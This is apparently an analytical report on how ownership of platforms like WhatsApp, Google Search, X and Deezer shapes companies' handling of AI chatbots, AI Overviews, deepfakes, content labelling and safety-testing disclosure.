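Meta's plan to use conversations with its AI assistant for advertising makes the WhatsApp ban on competitors' chatbots more valuable to the company. Before October 2025, a competitor's chatbot on WhatsApp took up some of Meta's capacity. Under the advertising plan, each question users asked a competitor could also deprive Meta of useful data. Meta announced the two policies two weeks apart, but the timing does not prove that one led to the other.

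### Chatbots that write first

Meta also lets people create chatbot characters with their own names and personalities. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked documents from Alignerr, a company helping to train some of these characters to message users unprompted. According to the documents, the purpose was to improve "re-engagement and user retention".

Meta confirmed that it was testing the feature and described its limits. A character could follow up only if the user had started a conversation and sent at least five messages within the past 14 days. If the user ignored the follow-up, the character would not send another. These rules prevent the worst spam, but they also limit follow-ups to people who have already shown some interest in the character and might be easiest to bring back.

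Any company with a chat app can send notifications, as xAI did with Grok's companions. Meta can also place a chatbot's message in an inbox where people expect to hear from friends. Meta gives outside companies less freedom on WhatsApp. They can send an ordinary reply only within 24 hours of the user's last message. After that, they must use a message template, which Meta charges for.

### What Meta let its chatbots say to children

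In August 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz published parts of an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

The standards allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. They prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but one example listed as acceptable had a chatbot praising an eight-year-old's body. They also allowed chatbots to write arguments that demeaned people because of their race, and false statements about real people if the text acknowledged that the statements were untrue.

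Meta confirmed that the document was real and said it had removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. It called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and a spokesperson acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. The document said that it described permissible behaviour, not ideal behaviour. It doesn't show how often chatbots had such conversations with children, but its examples of acceptable answers were detailed and several departments had approved them, so they were probably deliberate.

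Horwitz also reported a possible motive. According to two people familiar with the meetings, Zuckerberg had scolded managers for moving too cautiously on companion chatbots and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. If this account is accurate, Meta's chief executive saw that some safety measures reduce engagement, which is the trade-off e represents in the earlier economic game, and pushed for looser restrictions.

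Documents from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, which Reuters reported in January 2026, show that Meta's child safety staff objected in early 2024 to plans for romantic chatbots. These included chatbots that would let adults interact with characters presented as under 18. One employee wrote that staff had pushed for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, and that managers had refused because of a decision by Zuckerberg.

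Meta accused the attorney general of selecting documents to create a misleading picture. It pointed out that the documents also showed Zuckerberg saying that younger users should not have access to explicit chatbots and that adults should not be able to create underage characters for romance. Both accounts can be true, since Zuckerberg seems to have accepted some limits and rejected others that his safety staff wanted. Either way, Meta's management had heard the objections more than a year before the public did, as X's management reportedly had with Grok.

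Meta made its limits for teenagers much stricter after the Reuters investigation. In late August 2025, it said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers or have romantic conversations with them, and that it would restrict which AI characters they could use. In October, it announced controls that would let parents block one-to-one chats with characters. In January 2026, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to all AI characters while it built a new version, although they could still use the main Meta AI assistant.

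Meta could impose these limits across Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp because it controlled the characters, the accounts and the systems for estimating users' ages. A separate developer would have had to rely on each platform to identify which users were children. But Meta already controlled all three in 2024, when its staff were asking for parental controls.

### Automated risk reviews

For years, Meta's reviewers assessed whether new features could threaten privacy, endanger children or spread harmful content, and product teams generally needed their approval to launch them. In May 2025, NPR reported on internal documents that described a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments.

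Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases, software immediately identifies the risks and lists the requirements for the feature, and the team then confirms that it has met them. A human reviews the project only in some cases, such as when it raises new kinds of risk or the team asks for a human review.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that it audited those decisions, and that it would still use human expertise for new and complex problems. Automating approval of minor changes, such as a new button colour, could work well because it would give reviewers more time for products such as companion chatbots. But the documents also showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

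Former employees raised a problem that audits might not solve. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. The people who answer the questionnaire also want to launch the feature. A team might honestly describe a chatbot's follow-up message as a small change to notifications without mentioning that the chatbot presents itself as a romantic partner.

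Internal review matters more on Meta's own apps because no outside customer can refuse the product, but human review, like automated review, doesn't guarantee safety. People from several departments read and approved the chatbot standards that Reuters published, which suggests that the outcome depends at least as much on what managers want from a review as on whether a person or a program does it.

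### From Llama to Muse Spark

Until 2025, Meta was the best-known American company that let people download its leading AI models. In April 2026 it released a model, Muse Spark, without making available its weights, the learned numbers people need to run a model on their own computers. Meta offered Muse Spark through its own apps and an API, and said it hoped to release later versions openly.

Owning the distribution platform cannot explain this change by itself, because Meta already owned Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp when it was giving Llama away. Owning those apps had made it easier to release the model for free. In a 2024 essay, Zuckerberg argued that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue because the company did not make its money by selling access to models. Llama's licence also barred the largest competing platforms from using it without Meta's permission.

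As assistants became more important, owning the apps may have begun to give Meta a reason to keep its model weights private. Meta now uses conversations with Meta AI to choose ads, and a small company could build a chatbot on Llama that competes for those conversations. Keeping the weights private makes it harder for competitors to offer an assistant as good as Meta's.

Other explanations seem at least as strong. Meta was spending far more on AI than when it first released Llama, and it can earn some of that money back by charging for an API, which would be hard to do if customers could download the same model for free. Zuckerberg had also written in July 2025 that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot withdraw it or reliably stop them from removing its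 safeguards.

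## Google's AI answers in Search and YouTube

Google, like Meta, can put its AI in front of people who came for something else. In May 2024, it began placing AI Overviews, short answers generated by a version of its Gemini model, above the links to other websites in Google Search. It also offers AI Mode, which gives chatbot-style answers in place of the usual results page. Google used to mainly direct searchers to pages that others had written, but now it also publishes its own answers.

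### From links to answers

Google's software determines whether a search would benefit from an AI Overview. If so, Gemini writes a summary based on web pages the search engine retrieves, and links to some of them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports the results of entering 55,393 trending US searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of the searches, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. By Google's count, more than 2 billion people use the feature.

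AI Overviews change what Google gains from accuracy. When Search only listed links, a false statement on a website was the publisher's mistake, and Google could lower the page's ranking. If an Overview contains a false statement, Google wrote it and put it at the top of the results page.

Google also has less reason to send people to other sites. It earns money when people click ads, and it has never charged websites for clicks on ordinary results. Those clicks helped Google because people who found what they wanted came back to search again. If an AI Overview satisfies someone without a visit to another site, that person still has a reason to come back to Google. The website loses a reader, while Google loses at most its share of the revenue from any ads it sells on that site.

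The effect on how long people spend searching is less clear. A traditional search engine succeeded by sending people away quickly, and Overviews may shorten visits further. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults for a month and found that they were more likely to end their session after seeing an Overview. AI Mode works more like ChatGPT, since each answer can lead to another question and another chance to show an ad.

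So far, Google seems to have kept its advertising while adding AI answers. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found ads on 2.2% of the pages with AI Overviews and none inside the Overviews, although Google's policies allow labelled ads there. Most of their searches were about sport, entertainment and news, which attract few advertisers, so the share of pages with ads is probably much higher for shopping searches.

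### Does Google favour its own pages?

An Overview usually cites about eight pages, some of which may be on sites Google owns. *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* (Deda, 2026) analysed 50,807 German health searches from December 2025 for SE Ranking, a company that sells search marketing tools. YouTube was the most cited site, with 20,621 of 465,823 citations (4.43%), followed by a German public broadcaster (3.04%) and the medical reference MSD Manuals (2.08%).

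YouTube ranked only 11th among the ordinary links for the same searches. That comparison exaggerates the difference because it leaves out the video boxes where YouTube often appears.

Another, harmless explanation for the links to YouTube is that the site is enormous and many hospitals publish advice there. Of the 25 videos that the Overviews cited most, 24 came from hospitals, clinics and other medical channels. But those 25 videos accounted for less than 1% of the YouTube links, and the rest may be worse.

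Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, collected responses from Google and the Chinese search engine Baidu to 1,920 health queries across 12 countries. YouTube was again the most cited source in Google's American results, ahead of the Mayo Clinic and the World Health Organization. Among the 11 most cited YouTube channels, those run by six hospital systems received about two-thirds of the citations. The 11 also included The Infographics Show, a general-interest channel.

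Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery also found that YouTube was cited most often, with 5.49% of citations across all subjects. But social and video platforms, including YouTube, together supplied only 14.2% of the Overviews' citations, compared with 49.9% of the links on the first page of results. Google therefore seems to filter out a lot of user-generated material, though we can't tell from these combined figures whether it filters YouTube less than TikTok or Reddit.

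A good test would compare YouTube videos with equally useful pages on other sites, as economists did for Amazon's products. None of these studies does that. Their results could mean that Google favours YouTube, or just that YouTube has a lot of relevant videos.

The evidence from AI Mode gives more reason to suspect that Google favors its own pages. *Is Google stealing your clicks in AI Mode?* (Deda, 2026) examined 1.3 million citations from 68,313 searches in February 2026. Google.com received 17.42% of them, up from 5.7% in June 2025. Of those links, 59% opened another page of Google search results and 36.1% led to Google's profiles of businesses.

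A business profile may well be the best source for a restaurant's opening hours, but there seems to be less reason for an answer to cite a list of search results. A user who follows that citation has to visit another page, where Google can show ads, before reaching an outside website.

Another company's tracking data differs somewhat. Search Engine Land's *Google is AI Mode’s No. 2 most-cited domain* reports that citations of google.com rose 8.4-fold in about two months, almost entirely because of business profiles and product cards. The two companies probably track different kinds of searches. Both found a sharp rise, but both also sell services to businesses worried about their visibility in AI answers.

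Baidu owns an encyclopedia and several publishing services. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that the most visible sources in Baidu's AI answers were mainly its own sites, and that Baidu drew on a narrower range of sources than Google did for Chinese-language searches. For health searches, however, Zha and Chang found that an independent medical site ranked first. China blocks many foreign websites, which leaves Baidu with fewer alternatives to its own sites.

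In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million for favoring its own services in ordinary search results, as described earlier. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, replied that the decision would force the company to remove features Europeans rely on, such as live hotel and flight prices, according to the Washington Examiner's *EU fines Google $1 billion over antitrust violations*.

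The Commission has not settled how the decision applies to AI answers. It is still discussing Google's proposals for AI Overviews and AI Mode with the company, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). One difficulty is that the decision concerns services distinct from Search. A flight-booking tool is fairly easy to separate from a search engine, but Google could argue that an AI Overview is just a better search result.

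### How many clicks websites lose

The best measurement comes from a randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 Americans, who installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For one group, the extension removed Overviews and moved the other results up. More than 95% of people in this group and the control group noticed no change or weren't sure.

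These were the results for searches that triggered an Overview:

| Average per search | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks on unpaid links to other websites | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Share of searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on other Google features | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Clicks on ads | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Overviews cut clicks to other websites by 38%, a figure Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8%. Only Overviews at the very top of the page had this effect.

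About 42% of searches triggered an Overview. These figures imply that websites lost roughly 15% of their clicks from Google across all searches. The loss would grow if Google showed Overviews more often.

People who didn't see Overviews were just as satisfied with Search and used it just as often. Ad clicks didn't change measurably either, but they were so rare that the experiment could have missed a difference large enough to matter to Google. The experiment also covered only desktop computers, and people may behave differently on phones.

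Research on Wikipedia points in the same direction. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compared visits to English articles with visits to the German and French versions after Google introduced Overviews in the US. It estimated that traffic to the English articles fell by 15%, according to Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because something else could have affected English Wikipedia at the same time.

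Google disputes that its answers are depriving websites of visitors. In August 2025 it said that total clicks from Search were roughly stable compared with a year earlier, and that clicks had become more valuable because people stayed longer on the sites they visited, but it gave no detailed figures. Total clicks could hold steady despite fewer clicks per search if people searched more, but hiding Overviews didn't change how often people in the experiment searched. Agarwal and Sen also found no difference in how long people stayed on a website or how often they left it immediately.

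In the long run, Google could suffer too. Its answers depend on pages that cost money to write, and at least half of the pages Overviews cite carry display ads. If those sites close, Gemini will have less to summarise. But Google benefits from an Overview immediately, while any decline in the web will be gradual and will also hurt its competitors.

### Letting publishers refuse

A publisher can block OpenAI's software from reading its site without losing any visitors from Google. But as late as spring 2026, it could keep its work out of Google's AI Overviews only by using controls that also affected its ordinary search listings. Owning Search therefore gave Google a bargaining advantage that a separate AI developer would not have had.

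In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google uses publishers' work in its AI answers without fair payment or a real chance to refuse. It is also examining whether Google trains its models on YouTube videos under unfair terms while keeping competing developers from using them (Fortune, 2025). Google said the complaint risked stifling innovation in a market that was "more competitive than ever".

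The Commission still seems to be gathering evidence in that investigation. Google announced an opt-out for publishers in June 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). The Commission then asked publishers whether the opt-out was useful, with answers due by 28 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*).

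Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July. French daily newspapers complained to the national competition authority in August (Euronews, *Google AI summaries*, 2026), and five French publishers' groups complained to the European Commission in October (Rijo, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, 2026). If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine Google up to 10% of the company's worldwide revenue.

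Britain has moved faster. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed binding rules on 3 June 2026, using its powers over companies with "strategic market status". The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to give publishers effective controls over how it uses their search content in generative AI, and to explain that use clearly. Google may not rank publishers lower in the rest of Search for opting out.

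The main deadline was 3 December 2026, and Google has another three months to offer controls for individual pages (CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026)). It had begun introducing some of the controls by August. However, PPC Land reports that Google told the CMA it was not feasible to remove material its models had already absorbed, so the opt-out cannot reverse that.

Opting out of AI Overviews may not bring a website's readers back. Suppose ten websites explain how to remove a wine stain and one withdraws. Google can write the same Overview from the other nine, and the site that withdrew still appears below it. Agarwal and Sen make this point about the British rules, and note that links inside Overviews supplied only about 8% of clicks. A newspaper with an exclusive story has more bargaining power, because Google can't easily find the information elsewhere.

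Suggested remedies include more prominent links or payments to publishers. Payments could replace some lost advertising revenue, but not the subscribers a newspaper gains when people visit its site. Large publishers would also negotiate a good price more easily than small ones.

### Wrong and harmful answers

Estimates of the error rate depend on the questions and on what counts as an error. The AI company Oumi tested Overviews for the New York Times with SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions written by OpenAI. It found that 85% of the Overviews were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to a newer Gemini model.

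The answers became harder to check at the same time. The share of correct answers that the linked sources did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder. In the February test, 39% of all Overviews were both correct and fully supported.

Google said the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains some wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people normally search for. It prefers a corrected version that its own researchers made. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by only about 3%. That answers the objection about wrong answers, but Google is probably right that everyday searches are easier than SimpleQA's questions.

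Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used real trending searches, split the resulting Overviews into 98,020 claims, and had an AI model compare each claim with the pages cited. The pages did not properly support 11% of the claims and directly contradicted 2.7%. Oumi found a higher share of unsupported claims, a third, partly because it checked claims only against the passages that Google's links highlighted, while Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used the full text of each page.

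Even 11% may be too high, because the researchers could not read posts and videos on social platforms and counted claims based on them as unsupported. If all those claims were supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts and similar pages had also changed by the time the researchers saved them.

Health answers did best, with 94.8% of claims supported, although the sample included only 74 health Overviews. This kind of test also misses cases where an Overview accurately repeats bad advice from a page.

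Medical experts who reviewed health Overviews for the Guardian found several dangerous answers. One told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which the experts said was wrong and could leave patients too weak for treatment. Another was misleading about liver blood tests and might lead seriously ill people to think they were healthy. Google said that many of the examples lacked context and that the vast majority of Overviews were accurate. The investigation did not estimate how common such answers were.

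Search Engine Journal reported that Google afterwards removed Overviews for some medical searches. Google had also made changes in 2024, after Overviews included advice to eat rocks and glue cheese to pizza. Google loses little by removing an Overview, because the ordinary links are still there. A company whose only product is a chatbot has no such fallback, so it must either answer or visibly refuse.

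### Does its reputation make Google careful?

Google has much more to lose from bad answers than a newcomer does. Its search advertising brought in more than $200 billion in 2025. If a scandal drove away one user in a thousand for a year, and revenue fell in proportion, Google would lose over $200 million. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would lose $50,000. The start-up might gain users from the attention, as xAI seems to have done with Grok.

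Some of Google's choices suggest it takes this risk seriously. In the study of trending searches, Overviews appeared for only 7.5% of political searches. They also relied less on social media than the ordinary results did, and their claims about health and politics had the best support.

But reputation restrains a company only if people notice its mistakes. Anyone can see that glue doesn't belong on pizza, but few people know the normal range for a liver test. Users also rarely check the answers. In the study of 900 Americans, people clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to pages with Overviews.

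Reputation also matters less if unhappy users have nowhere better to go. For years Google had little reason to fear losing them, but ChatGPT has changed that. Competition gives Google more reason to protect its reputation, but it may also tempt the company to release AI answers before they are fully reliable. The experiment found no sign that Overviews increased searches or ad clicks, so Google may be offering them mainly to stop people from taking their questions to a competitor.

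### The American remedies

Competition from AI also influenced the US government's case against Google. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying companies such as Apple to make Google their default search engine. The Justice Department asked the judge to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

In September 2025, Mehta refused to order a sale. He instead barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, and required it to share some search data with qualified competitors. He included Gemini in the ban to stop Google from securing the market for AI assistants as it had secured the market for search. Under the ruling, a phone maker that installs Gemini can also install ChatGPT.

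Google may still pay for default placement, as long as the deal isn't exclusive. Critics of the ruling argue that this leaves Google's main advantage intact, because most people keep whatever their phone or browser offers first. KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, similarly argues that the British proposals would do little to open distribution channels to competing search engines. Google appealed the ruling in January 2026, and the Justice Department appealed the following month.

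The ruling limits how Google can use other companies' phones and browsers to reach people, but it leaves Google free to put Gemini's answers at the top of its own search page. The EU has gone further. The European Commission (2026) has specified how Google must share search data and how Android must work with other companies' AI services.

### AI video on YouTube

On YouTube, Google has to balance its interests as an AI developer and as the owner of a video site. In September 2025 it began letting people who make Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, generate clips for free with a version of its video model, Veo. YouTube labelled the clips as AI-made and added an invisible watermark.

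Two months earlier, YouTube had clarified its rules on what it calls "inauthentic content". Creators cannot earn a share of advertising revenue from mass-produced or repetitive videos, such as hundreds of near-identical clips made from a template. Creators may still use AI, and the rule does not by itself remove mass-produced or repetitive videos from the site, but it gives creators less reason to make them.

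This policy makes commercial sense. YouTube already has more human-made videos than anyone could watch, so it gains little from another thousand automated ones, and viewers and advertisers may dislike them. OpenAI's Sora had no such library and relied on its users to fill the feed with generated videos. However, YouTube may still earn money from ads beside an AI video whose creator is not eligible for a share.

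## Cases where developer and platform are separate, and how safety testing compares

Grok, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Google's AI answers all reached people through platforms their developers owned. When something went wrong, it was hard to tell how much ownership mattered, because two separate companies might have made the same mistakes. Some harmful AI content has spread where the developer and the platform were separate companies, and we can compare how those companies responded. Researchers have also begun to compare how carefully developers test their models.

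### The Taylor Swift images

On 24 January 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. One post got more than 45 million views and stayed up for about 17 hours before X suspended the account, according to Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*. The same pictures had appeared a day earlier in a Telegram group for abusive images of women, whose members used Designer, a free Microsoft tool that ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 image model.

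Microsoft held a stake in OpenAI but did not control it, and neither company owned X. Each of the three could see and change only part of what happened:

| Company | Role | Response | What it couldn't easily see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Trained DALL-E 3 | Investigated an earlier warning and found no way past its filters | What people did with images made in Microsoft's tool |
| Microsoft | Ran Designer | Blocked the relevant keywords within hours of the story gaining attention, then added protections | Where people posted the images |
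| X | Carried the posts | Suspended the account after about 17 hours, then blocked searches for Swift's name | Which tool, request and user produced an image |

Associated Press' *X blocks some Taylor Swift searches as deepfake explicit images circulate* (2024) reports that people could get around the search block simply by putting quotation marks around Swift's name. Some of the images had already reached Facebook. X lifted the block on 29 January, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Musk announced plans to hire 100 moderators in Texas by the end of the year (B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes*).

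Microsoft acted quickly once the story was public. It earned nothing from the 45 million views on X, and it sells software to companies that would not want to be linked to such pictures. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reports that Microsoft tightened Designer after journalists traced the images to the group. In its first statement, Microsoft said only that it was investigating, so the evidence that its tool was used comes mainly from that reporting.

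X was slow to remove sexual images made with Designer, even though it had no stake in that tool. This suggests that X would have been bad at removing Grok's sexual images even if its owner hadn't developed Grok. Platformer blames the slow response on Musk's dismantling of X's safety teams after he bought the company. X had this weakness before the Grok case, so owning the model can't explain it.

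However, X was even slower to respond to Grok, taking about ten days to put Grok's image tool behind a paywall and longer to restrict edits of real people. The two cases also differ in other ways. Swift is one of the most famous people in the world, and the White House commented on the images of her within days, while most of the women in Grok's pictures had no such support.

### A warning that went to the wrong company

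Almost two months before the images spread, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones reported what he believed was a way around DALL-E 3's safeguards. According to GeekWire, he told his managers on 1 December 2023, and they asked him to use Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. The team that ran it replied the same day that it monitored Microsoft's own network and user accounts, suggested that he try OpenAI's website, and closed the case.

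Jones wrote to OpenAI on 9 December and got no reply. Five days later he published a letter urging OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3. He deleted the letter after his manager told him Microsoft's lawyers demanded it. Microsoft says one of its senior product leaders passed his report to OpenAI. Both companies say they investigated and found that his technique did not get past their filters, so we can't assume that a better response would have prevented the Swift images.

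Even if the companies are right about the technique, the company running the product handled the report poorly. When its employee found a possible fault in the model, it told him to contact the supplier through a public website. X's safety staff similarly couldn't find the right team at xAI, even though the two companies had the same owner.

Warnings can get lost inside a single company as well as between two. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, Jones (2024) told Microsoft's board in March 2024 that the company's Office of Responsible AI took reports through an email address that reached five people, and that it gave out no tracking numbers. He wrote that a senior leader on the image product had told him reports sent there were not forwarded to the product team. This is one critic's account.

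Jones also sent the board an archive of more than 200 worrying images. In his tests, the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a woman in underwear beside the car. OpenAI had disclosed in October 2023 that an early version of DALL-E 3 could occasionally produce suggestive images, especially of women, from harmless prompts. Microsoft could filter prompts and generated images, add a warning or withdraw the tool, but only OpenAI could retrain the model. Jones asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool. When it refused, he suggested that it add warnings and change the app's age rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+".

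He contrasted Microsoft with Google, which had just stopped its Gemini app from generating pictures of people after some of those pictures caused offence. Google owned both the model and the app, so in this case the integrated company took the more drastic step, though it was responding to a public scandal while Microsoft was responding to an employee's complaints.

The theory of shared investment predicts that separate firms will do too little safety work when each collects only part of the reward. The December report loosely fits that prediction, but the theory is about how much work firms do, and the problem in the report looks more like confusion over which firm was responsible.

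### Sora videos on other platforms

OpenAI tried to solve part of this problem by adding a watermark and hidden metadata to its Sora videos, but both can be lost when a video leaves the app. A person can crop or paint over the watermark, and the metadata may be lost if someone records the screen or a platform converts the file to another format. OpenAI's search tools can still trace a video, but only if someone asks OpenAI to check it.

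Websites that removed Sora's watermark appeared within about a week of the launch, 404 Media reported in October 2025. The same month, the Washington Post uploaded a Sora video to eight large platforms to see which would tell viewers it was fake. Only YouTube did, in the video's description, where few people would look. One video is a very small test, but the platforms were well placed to pass it, since Sora was in the news and a standard for reading the metadata already existed.

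Separate ownership made labelling harder because OpenAI knew which videos Sora had generated, but other platforms controlled how they were displayed. The platforms also had a financial reason to welcome the videos, because they could sell ads around clips that OpenAI had paid to generate. OpenAI earned nothing from those views unless a video led someone to try Sora.

### Deezer's treatment of AI music

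Deezer, a French music streaming service, receives far more AI content than it wants. In October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). In August 2025 it was receiving nearly 30,000 a day, about a fifth of uploads (Michigan Public, 2025).

Deezer runs every upload through a detector that looks for patterns left by music generators such as Suno and Udio. Deezer labels the tracks it catches and excludes them from editors' playlists and algorithmic recommendations. By August 2026 it had kept more than 42 million tracks out of recommendations. It doesn't delete them, so people can still find them by searching, but Deezer planned to let users hide them from search results by the end of the year.

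Few people seem to miss the AI tracks. They account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer says that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters upload cheap songs and have software play them to collect royalties. If the 85% figure still held, people listening to AI music would account for 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

Deezer's researchers have acknowledged that its detector recognises only music from certain tools and that people can bypass it, so the true number of AI tracks could be higher. Deezer says the detector has since become better at recognising music from generators it was not trained on. Labels are useful because listeners can't easily identify AI music themselves. In a survey that Deezer commissioned, 97% of participants failed to identify which of three songs were made by AI.

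Deezer has no music generator to promote, but it still isn't neutral. Streaming services pay musicians from a shared pool, so fake streams take money from the artists and record companies that Deezer depends on. Deezer also sells its detector to other companies, which gives it a reason to publicise how much AI music there is.

Deezer's incentives would change if it owned an AI music generator. Suppose a streaming service could fill a "music for studying" playlist with its own generated tracks and pay no royalties on them. It would still want to block fraudsters, but it would lose money by excluding its own music from recommendations. The Deezer case shows what a platform may do when AI content is mainly a cost. A platform that licensed a popular generator might also behave differently from Deezer.

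### Labels on content from a company's own tools

A company that owns both an image generator and a social network should find it easy to label the generator's images on the network, because it can put a hidden mark in each one and program the network to look for it. If it fails to label them, it can't blame the difficulty of detecting images from other companies' generators.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested how reliably large platforms label AI-generated content in 2025 by publishing 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos. The platforms labelled only about 30% of them. Owning both the AI tool and the platform makes reliable labelling possible, but Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools.

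The audit did not determine why. Different teams may run the generator and the social network, and an image may lose its mark when someone edits it. Labels can also reduce a platform's revenue. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, analyse a platform that takes a share of creators' earnings and must decide whether to require them to disclose AI use. In their analysis, viewers value a labelled post less, and they trust a creator less if the platform catches undisclosed AI use.

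In this analysis, a disclosure rule benefits the platform only when AI content is fairly good and moderately cheap to make. If the content is poor, the rule mostly discourages people from using AI without making the content better. If the content is very good, labeling it reduces the value of some of the platform's best material. The platform's best policy therefore becomes less strict as AI improves. Creators as a group lose from disclosure even when the platform gains.

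The paper does not consider platforms that own a generator, but a simple example shows how ownership might matter. Suppose a video would bring in $100 and a label reduces that by 20%. If the platform keeps 40% and the creator gets the rest, the label costs the platform $8. If the platform made the video itself and keeps everything, the label costs it $20. (The paper puts typical commissions at 30% to 45%, but the 20% loss is invented.)

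The owner already knows which videos it made, so it doesn't have to detect them. It may also lose more trust if viewers discover that it hid their origin. Without knowing how large these effects are, we can't say whether an owner would label more or less than a platform that carries other people's AI content.

Whether a platform's owner develops AI models can't explain whether the platform requires creators to disclose AI use. According to Wu, Zhang and Mehra, Meta and YouTube require disclosure of some uses, while X, Reddit and Bluesky have no general requirement. Meta, YouTube's owner Google and the owner of X all develop large AI models, while Bluesky, a small social network, doesn't.

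### What developers publish about testing

Developers usually describe their safety tests in a system card or model card released with the model, but some cards are published late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before its model card, and xAI released Grok 4 that July and its model card the following month. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that OpenAI would not publish a system card for GPT-4.1 because the company did not consider it a frontier model.

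OpenAI first offered GPT-4.1 only to software makers, through its API, and did not publish a system card for it. It did publish one for Sora 2, which reached people through OpenAI's own app. This is the opposite of what we would expect if owning distribution always reduced testing, or at least openness about it. But OpenAI may have thought that realistic fake videos were riskier than a modest improvement in a text model.

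*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) drew on 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 1,178 concerned safety and reliability. Company research increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers covered what Strauss and colleagues call high-stakes areas of actual use, such as misinformation, persuasion, medical advice and finance.

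The figure for universities was 6%, so companies' commercial interests can't be the whole explanation. University researchers may want to study how people use chatbots but rarely have the data. The study excluded system cards and could not count work that companies kept private, so it measures published research, not the amount of testing.

Strauss and colleagues note that separate ownership also has a weakness. A developer's own app often has filters and other safeguards that are missing when another company uses the model through an API. That company is then responsible for adding them, and hardly any research has been published on how well companies do so. Anthropic built a privacy-preserving tool for studying conversations, but Strauss and colleagues say it covered people using Anthropic's app and not people using its business customers' products.

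Independent indexes try to combine such evidence into a single grade. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the grades that a panel of experts had given seven developers:

| Developer | Grade | Owned distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | Chat app |
| OpenAI | C | Chat app |
| Google DeepMind | C− | Search, video, email and phones |
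| xAI | D | Social network and chat app |
| Meta | D | Social networks and messaging |
| Zhipu AI | F | Chat app |
| DeepSeek | F | Chat app |

The top five grades fit the idea that owning a large platform makes a developer less careful, but the bottom two went to Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, which own no social network and give many of their models away. The index relied heavily on what companies had published, and Chinese developers face different rules and expectations about disclosure. The grades are well over a year old, and the panel gave them before OpenAI opened Sora.

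Staff numbers, such as those reported for xAI and OpenAI, are even harder to compare, because companies assign different work to their safety teams.

### Letting outsiders in

A developer that puts a model in its own app has no outside buyer to satisfy, but it can invite independent evaluators to look for problems.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given access similar to an employee's to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

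OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on an agreed range of subjects and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

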